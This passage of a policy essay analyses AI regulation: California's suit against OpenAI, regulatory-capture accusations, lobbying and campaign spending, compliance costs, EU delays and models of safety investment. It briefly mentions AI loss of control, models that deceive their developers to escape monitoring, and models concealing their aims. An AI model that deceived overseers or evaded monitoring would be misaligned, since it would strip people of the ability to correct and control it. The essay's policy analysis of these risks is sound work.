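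Prosecutors have now turned to those dangers too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. The heading of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so an attack that damages computers may not have to be reported on that ground. (A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.)

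OpenAI had also accepted binding safety commitments in 2025, when it needed California's approval to restructure. They included a committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Because OpenAI needed the approval, the attorney general could get commitments from it without waiting for the legislature to pass a law for all AI companies.

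The prospect of more suits like California's gives developers a strong reason to improve how they contain and monitor their models, probably a stronger one than a $1 million fine. But it also gives them a reason to promise less publicly. California's case relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards, and a company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

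## Do leading AI companies seek strict rules to burden their rivals?

Most leading AI companies have lobbied for weaker rules, which is the opposite of what they are accused of. Anthropic is the main exception, but it too has asked legislators to soften strict bills. The state laws it supports also exempt nearly all the small developers that critics think it wants to harm.

### Who makes the accusation?

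In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

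Investors and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been saying similar things for years. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, used Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI executives who wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress suspected the same by September 2026.

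Sacks could have made a better case against Anthropic. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes a framework, so a law requiring both adds little to its costs. Legislators also depend on large developers to explain the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in industries where innovation is fast, regulators know less than companies, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A law that exempts small firms today also creates duties that a later legislature could extend to them, so Anthropic could eventually benefit from a law that harms nobody now.

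But Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role. Encode and other advocacy groups sponsored the California bills, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only five days before the legislature passed it. Amodei rebutted the accusations a week later (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would be unlikely to propose exempting them, unless it expected a later legislature to remove the exemption.

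### Does the industry mostly try to weaken rules?

Other critics accuse AI companies of capturing regulators to avoid rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

They drew 25 of the articles from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. To select these, they began with 24,629 search results, kept the Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "openai" or "antitrust", removed those that looked irrelevant, and sampled from the remaining 181.

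Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and entirely different ones for 35. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 249 instances of capture, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

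The low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply, so another team might have reached quite different totals. Some categories are also so broad that a report of a company breaking copyright law can count as capture, even if the company had no influence over any regulator. The choice of articles also strongly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether it changed any rules.

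The 27 mechanisms do not include supporting a strict rule to burden competitors. The closest two are the use of a dominant position to set standards, and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. The study is decent evidence that companies often argue against rules, but it could easily have missed the behaviour that Sacks alleges.

### What have the companies asked legislators for?

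OpenAI's record fits the second accusation better than the first. When Altman called for licensing in May 2023, he told the Senate that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects. About a week later, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. Documents that *TIME* obtained from the European Commission show that OpenAI argued privately in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. OpenAI was trying to reduce its own duties under the law, and its position would also have helped other developers of general-purpose models.

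The table compares positions on the main American proposals.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Federal law overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Opposes it without a strict federal law |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU standards instead | Welcomed the final version | Asked for it in 2025 |
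| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed | Opposed it through an industry group | Lobbied for it in 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Warned that it could squeeze out start-ups | Funded a campaign against one of its authors | Supports it |

SB 1047 was leading AI companies' best opportunity to burden smaller rivals. It would have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it did not exempt companies with low revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Clark later criticised the first version of the RAISE Act partly because its fines could hurt smaller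 companies.

The companies now disagree most clearly about pre-emption. On 4 June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Six days later Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In late November CCIA, a technology trade group, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, though the industry had lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast,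 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Anthropic opposes a weak national law even though replacing many state rules with one would save it money. It clearly wants something other than the lowest compliance costs for itself, perhaps safety or an advantage over competitors.

### How much have they spent on lobbying?

AI developers have quickly increased their lobbying from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September,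 the most of any big technology company.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* adds up what OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent on lobbying. They spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

Companies have to disclose which bills they lobbied on but not what they wanted changed. We can therefore infer from lobbying totals that companies think more is at stake, but almost nothing about whether they want stricter rules. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI in the first half of the year and has publicly asked for more regulation, so not all of this money should be counted as opposition to rules.

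### What did the campaign money buy?

Campaign spending is easier to interpret, because the two main networks of super PACs have opposite aims. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.)

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Amodei gave $1 million |
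| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Earle reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action. But Anthropic barred the group from spending that money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that can pay for its other work with restricted money can spend more of its unrestricted money on elections.

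By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups that favoured lighter regulation had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). One critic was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The two sides fought hardest over Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get an opponent of regulation into Congress. In the biggest AI-funded contest of the general election, two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million backing a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost. Most Republicans that either network supported in close races also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,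 2026).

Win rates can make the networks look more powerful than they are. CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two still to vote. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a crypto network got a similar record by backing candidates who were already likely to win. The crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

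OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides, although the same state laws cover both companies. If strict rules reliably helped market leaders, we would expect both to be on the same side. Anthropic might want to burden OpenAI, which no exemption protects. But that would require a rule that is much harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, and the current state laws require little that OpenAI wasn't already doing.

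### Which companies do the laws cover?

The laws use computing power, money or both to decide which developers must meet their strictest duties.

| Law | Computing used to train a model | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 calculations | Training cost over $100 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, including affiliates |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | More than 10^26 | Over $100 million spent on training such models |
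| RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | No threshold |

SB 53's main duties almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, has billions of dollars in revenue. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so any such list is partly guesswork. A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents.

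The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue exemption. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, enough for the EU's systemic-risk duties but not for California's. DeepSeek's V3, which alarmed American developers when the Chinese company released it in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 and falls below both thresholds. The EU law is therefore more likely than the American ones to burden a small developer. Yet OpenAI lobbied to weaken an early version of the EU law, and so did Mistral, a much smaller French company. As Stigler found with oil refineries, small firms can have a lot of influence over rules that threaten them.

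### How much does compliance cost?

Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 calculations costs roughly $140 million in chip time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, priced here at $2 each. Newer chips do the same work for less money, but the estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

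Estimates of compliance costs are much less reliable. In 2025 the economist Will Rinehart asked several chatbots how much work the first version of the RAISE Act would require, and their answers ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that work would cost $0.2 million to $0.6 million. These estimates may be very inaccurate, and a company could spend much more if it had to run new tests or improve its security. The table therefore shows three possible costs.

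| Yearly cost of compliance | Compared with a $140 million training run | Share of revenue for a company with $500 million | Share of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| $5 million | 4% | 1% | 0.007% |
| $50 million | 36% | 10% | 0.07% |

Anthropic would recover a cost of $5 million if its prices rose by only about 0.008%, so that cost would hardly discourage it from supporting a rule that removed a competitor.

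Current state laws are unlikely to remove any rivals from the market. A small developer exempt from the main duties has no reason to leave or raise its prices, and a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford $5 million in compliance costs. Anthropic would then gain roughly nothing. But a law that cost $50 million a year could seriously hurt a company just above the threshold. The incentive to burden rivals is weak under today's laws but would grow if fixed costs rose and the exemptions stayed narrow.

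### Could an exempt company still lose out?

A law can hurt small companies that it doesn't cover. A bank that gets a detailed safety report from OpenAI may demand one from every supplier, and a court deciding whether a small developer was careless may look at what the law requires of large ones. Start-ups that build products on free models would also suffer if a law led Meta or another large developer to stop releasing them. Opponents of SB 1047 emphasized this last risk.

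Fixed thresholds also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. By the earlier calculation, reaching the EU's threshold costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. SB 53 reduces this problem with its revenue test. A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and remain exempt from the main duties until its revenue exceeds the limit. California must also review the law's definitions every year.

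### Which stricter rules would favour incumbents?

Licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023, would probably burden rivals of the leading companies. Even a fair regulator may approve familiar companies sooner, as the FDA does with drug makers. For an AI start-up spending $20 million a month, a three-month delay would cost $60 million, more than any compliance cost in the table. Exempting less capable models, as OpenAI suggested, would help most start-ups but not one trying to compete at the frontier.

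Liability works differently, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a model causes $10 billion of damage, a start-up with $50 million goes bankrupt and leaves the other $9.95 billion unpaid, while a large developer may have to pay it all. Liability alone therefore tends to favour small firms. The large developers' resistance to SB 1047 makes sense, since they had more to lose in court. Compulsory insurance could reverse the small firms' advantage, because a start-up would have to pay premiums before it had many customers.

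Rules on open-weight models could exclude some competitors. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them, so it couldn't meet a duty to monitor users or shut the model down. In November 2025 LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic keeps its main models' weights private, so it would gain more from such a duty than OpenAI, which released open-weight models in August 2025. But SB 53 imposes no such duty, and legislators had already limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control.

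Chinese competition limits how much American companies can raise prices, which makes it harder for them to profit from domestic rules. If compliance made American models more expensive, some customers could switch to a free Chinese model, and a state regulator would struggle to control one that people had already downloaded.

American developers have also asked for measures aimed directly at Chinese competitors. OpenAI suggested in March 2025 that the government restrict the use of Chinese models, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China. These measures fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than SB 53 does, because they burden competitors and cost the American developers almost nothing. Both companies cite national security, a serious reason for such limits, so the commercial benefit doesn't prove a commercial motive.

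### Does Anthropic want a level playing field?

Anthropic says it supports SB 53 because competition could lead developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, and a law would hold them all to the same minimum. This is plausible, and we would expect a company that fears losing to less careful rivals to drop a promise to slow down or stop even if others did not, as Anthropic did.

Some of the companies' other choices tell us more about their motives than a request for a common standard does.

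| Choice | A company trying to burden rivals would | A company seeking a common standard would | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting small developers | Usually oppose it | Accept it if their models are less dangerous | Anthropic proposed an exemption in SB 53, and OpenAI suggested one in 2023 |
| Making compliance cheaper for others | Keep its methods private | Share tests and tools | Anthropic has released some testing tools for free, but withholds research that could help competitors |
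| Enforcing the rule against itself | Prefer rules that it already meets | Accept independent checks that it might fail | Anthropic accepts outside evaluators, but sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047 |
| Drafting laws in private | Add burdens that fall mainly on others | Ask for what it supports in public | OpenAI privately sought lighter EU duties |

The exemptions are the strongest evidence against the accusation, and Anthropic's requests to weaken SB 1047 also count against it. The evidence on sharing is harder to interpret, since a company can have safety reasons to withhold research that would make models more capable. Private drafts can be especially useful evidence because they contain the exact thresholds and exemptions a company would choose. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's drafts leaked in October 2026 and put the company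 on the defensive.

A Senate draft bill from September 2026 would test the companies' motives better than the state laws have. It would require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If a blocked release cost Anthropic 5 percent of one month's revenue, the company would lose about $280 million at its recent rate of sales. A company that supported both the power to block models and an exemption for less capable ones would risk far more of its own money than it did by endorsing SB 53.

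## Which features of an expected law would bring AI safety work forward?

An expected law would bring the most AI safety work forward if developers knew what it would require, believed its start date and couldn't avoid it by releasing a model early. The American elections of November 2026 mostly raised the chance that a vague law will pass, which would bring less work forward.

### How likely is a federal law?

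In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI before the elections, except perhaps with a weak measure on electricity costs. The Democrats then won both houses, and the next morning Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation looked much more likely. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a leading House Democrat on AI policy, plans bills that would require independent experts to test the leading models and would clarify that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

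President Trump can veto any of this, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would still need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the veto favours a light-touch law. Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the routine bills Congress must pass each year.

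Share prices are a poor guide to the odds of regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) reports that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the vote. But investors were also worried that spending on data centres wouldn't pay off.

Even if a law has become much more likely, its content is still unclear. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democratic Party to fracture because many different types of Democrat won and they agree on little. Suppose the elections raised the chance of a law from 20 to 70 percent, and a developer thinks its preparations have a 50 percent chance of fitting the final text. The chance that a law passes and the preparations fit it is then 35 percent, well below the 63 percent that justified early investment in the worked example. If the sponsors agreed on a text and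 the chance of fitting it rose to 95 percent, the combined chance would be about 67 percent, and the developer should start investing.

Trump's order of December 2025 created a different doubt, about whether states could enforce laws they had already passed. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. But an order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's SB 53 around the same time. These are only weak evidence that the order made no difference, because the framework was cheap to write and California's law was due to take effect within weeks. The order is more likely to have affected expensive preparations for duties that were further away. Smith expects the patchwork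 of state laws to survive the elections, but also thinks a federal standard is possible, so a developer preparing for New York's law still can't be sure how long it will apply.

### What happened when the EU moved its deadlines?

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies knew a law was coming but still lacked many of the details. In 2026 the EU postponed the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

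| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to the code of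 practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

Companies don't have to disclose how much they had prepared, so it is hard to say who lost by starting early. A maker of hiring software that was ready in August 2026 may have committed to 16 months of record-keeping and human oversight that its competitors could put off. If this work cost €100,000 a month, the company would spend €1.6 million, and it might have to redo some of the work when the missing standards are published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most visible early preparers in AI, lost much less because the EU left the duties on their models in place. They had signed the code of practice a year before fines began.

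The postponement may also have made companies less willing to believe the next date will hold. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than substantive and that the EU only gained time. If so, the same problems could return in 2027, and a company that expects another delay has a reason to wait.

A legislature could avoid this by making the duties apply a fixed time, such as a year, after the standards are published. But companies help write technical standards, and this would give them a reason to work slowly. So the law would also need a final date when the duties apply even if the standards are unfinished, and simpler requirements to use until they are ready.

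### Why is AI harder to prepare for?

AI products change faster than laws do. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. A developer of these models that had prepared carefully for the original proposal would not have been ready for the rules later added for its main product.

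Some safety research is much slower. A developer can write an incident-reporting procedure in a month, but nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to tell whether a model is concealing its aims. The company in the worked example could wait and still buy the safety system at a higher price, but a developer that waits to begin this research may not have a working method by the deadline, however much it spends.

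An expected law may not encourage developers to start safety research early, because regulators rarely require something that nobody can do. If every developer neglects the research, the law will probably require less. A rule that requires "the best available method" weakens the incentive further, since a developer that invents a better method then has to meet a higher standard. A rule that forbids certain uses until a developer can show they are safe gives developers a stronger reason to do the research, but legislators would have to be willing to keep a valuable product off the market.

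Competitors can also gain when a developer delays a release. If holding back a model for a month cost Anthropic 2 percent of a year's sales, it would lose about $1.3 billion at its recent rate of sales. A law that binds every developer from the same day reduces this disadvantage, but only from that day. We should therefore expect developers to prepare early in ways that don't slow releases, such as hiring staff and building tests, but to start delaying releases only once the law applies.

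### What should happen to models already on sale?

A law that exempts existing models could cause a rush of releases just before it takes effect, as the 2007 diesel standard did with truck sales. Customers soon move to newer models, so the exemption would lose value faster than it does for a truck, which can stay on the road for decades. But a developer needs to release only one exempt model to serve millions of customers, while a truck buyer has to buy each exempt truck separately.

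How a law defines a new model strongly affects whether it brings safety work forward. If an exemption for models released before the deadline also covers later versions, a developer could release a basic model in time and keep improving it for years. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a report for substantially modified models as well as new ones. Open-weight models are harder to deal with because the developer can't recall them.

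The EU gave some existing systems a short grace period instead of a permanent exemption. Certain companies whose systems were already generating text, images or other content before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet a transparency duty. A four-month delay is too short to make it very profitable to rush systems out before the August date. But the same grace period for safety testing would let a developer release a dangerous model and test it while people were using it, so grace periods suit labelling and paperwork requirements better than safeguards against catastrophe.

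### Should the law cover developers or the companies that use their models?

Many companies build products on someone else's AI model, so a legislature has to decide who is responsible for making the product safe. Two formal models differ on what happens if the legislature chooses badly.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety. A developer and an adapter, which turns the developer's model into a product, then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer makes the model somewhat safe, and the adapter can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

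Suppose the product earns 1 for each unit of safety, the two companies split this equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Without a law, each company adds safety until the marginal cost reaches 0.5, its share of the revenue from another unit. Each therefore adds 0.25 units, bringing the product's safety to 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

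Now the regulator requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds. Under this rule, the developer knows that if it adds nothing, the adapter will have to supply the whole 0.40. The adapter would pay 0.16 and receive 0.20, so it would stay in business. The developer would receive 0.20 for doing nothing, which is better than 0.1875, so the law makes the product less safe.

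| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the adapter's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the adapter's product | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the law backfires if the adapter's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A higher minimum makes the product safer but leaves the adapter with no profit. Duties on both companies make the product safer and raise both profits.

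*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer service chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add safety work of their own before competing for customers. Because the firms pay for any accidents, each has a level of safety it wants to reach and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied.

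Suppose each firm wants 10 units and the provider supplies 4 of them.

| Rule | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Provider must supply at least 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Provider must supply at least 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Each product must reach 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A moderate duty on the provider only shifts safety work from its customers to the provider, but this can still be useful because the provider's work benefits every customer. With five firms, three extra units of work by the provider replace 15 units of separate work. Tsoy finds that without a duty the provider may invest too little, because it can't recover the full benefit through its fees. A duty on the product makes it safer once the required minimum exceeds what the firms would have chosen. If either duty is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market.

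Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies agree on shares before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it then invests less. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, and firms won't pay as much for an AI model that leaves them with more work. This seems closer to how companies buy access to frontier models. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and customers have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

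Neither model includes anticipation. Both treat the rule as already announced and assume that companies obey it. We can extend the first example by supposing that the developer has to invest before it learns whether the 0.40 minimum for adapters will pass, while the adapter can wait to find out. The developer then keeps adding 0.25 unless the chance of passage is above 80 percent. At 90 percent, it adds only 0.025. If the law passes, the product reaches 0.40. If the law fails, the adapter adds its usual 0.25 and the product reaches only 0.275, little more than half of what the companies would have provided if nobody had proposed the law.

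### How could legislators encourage early work?

Congress could pass a law soon and have its duties start later. Developers would no longer have to guess whether a law was coming or what it would require. However, the requirements could be out of date by the time they applied, or Congress could postpone them as the EU did. Congress could reduce the first risk by putting lasting duties in the law, such as reporting incidents and giving outside testers access, and letting a regulator update the technical tests. Developers would then be less certain about the tests, but they could start work on the other duties.

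A regulator could also protect companies that comply early. For example, it could promise that any developer that met the published draft would count as complying for two years after the final rule took effect, even if the final rule was different. This would remove much of the risk of preparing for the wrong version. But it could also keep poor standards in force, because the regulator would have to accept tests it knew were inadequate until the two years ended, and companies that had built their systems around those tests would lobby for an extension. Protecting developers for publishing a good policy would be especially risky, because a good policy doesn't guarantee working safeguards. The protection should expire quickly, cover fines but not lawsuits by people who are harmed, and end if the developer learns that its safeguards don't work. Subsidies for safety work avoid the problem of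 keeping poor standards in force, and in Tsoy's model they increase both safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them.

Making developers liable for harm that occurs before the rule takes effect would give them a reason to act however likely they thought the rule was. Trahan's planned liability bill could have this effect if it applied soon after passage. Whether Congress adds liability may matter more than how it divides it. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability increases safety investment if companies can prevent most of the accidents, but can reduce it otherwise, because lower profits leave less reason to invest. Liability also gives developers the least incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which could bankrupt them. Applying a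 new standard to past conduct would also raise a fairness problem, so Congress would do better to announce the liability before the conduct it covers.

The last option is for duties to begin when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, instead of on a fixed date. A developer that expected its next model to be able to help someone make a biological weapon would need safeguards ready before releasing it. Releasing the model early wouldn't avoid the duty, and a developer whose models stayed below the threshold wouldn't have to pay for safeguards it didn't need. Safety frameworks already work roughly this way, so developers have some practice.

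But a developer that measures its own models has a reason not to look hard for the ability that would trigger the duty. Even an honest developer may struggle to measure it, as Anthropic did when its models became too capable for most of the relevant tests. Trahan's proposed independent testing would help more with the incentive problem than with the difficulty of measurement. The testers would need access to models well before release, and the law would have to specify what happens when they can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Developers have little reason to pay for better tests if they can treat an unclear result as a pass.
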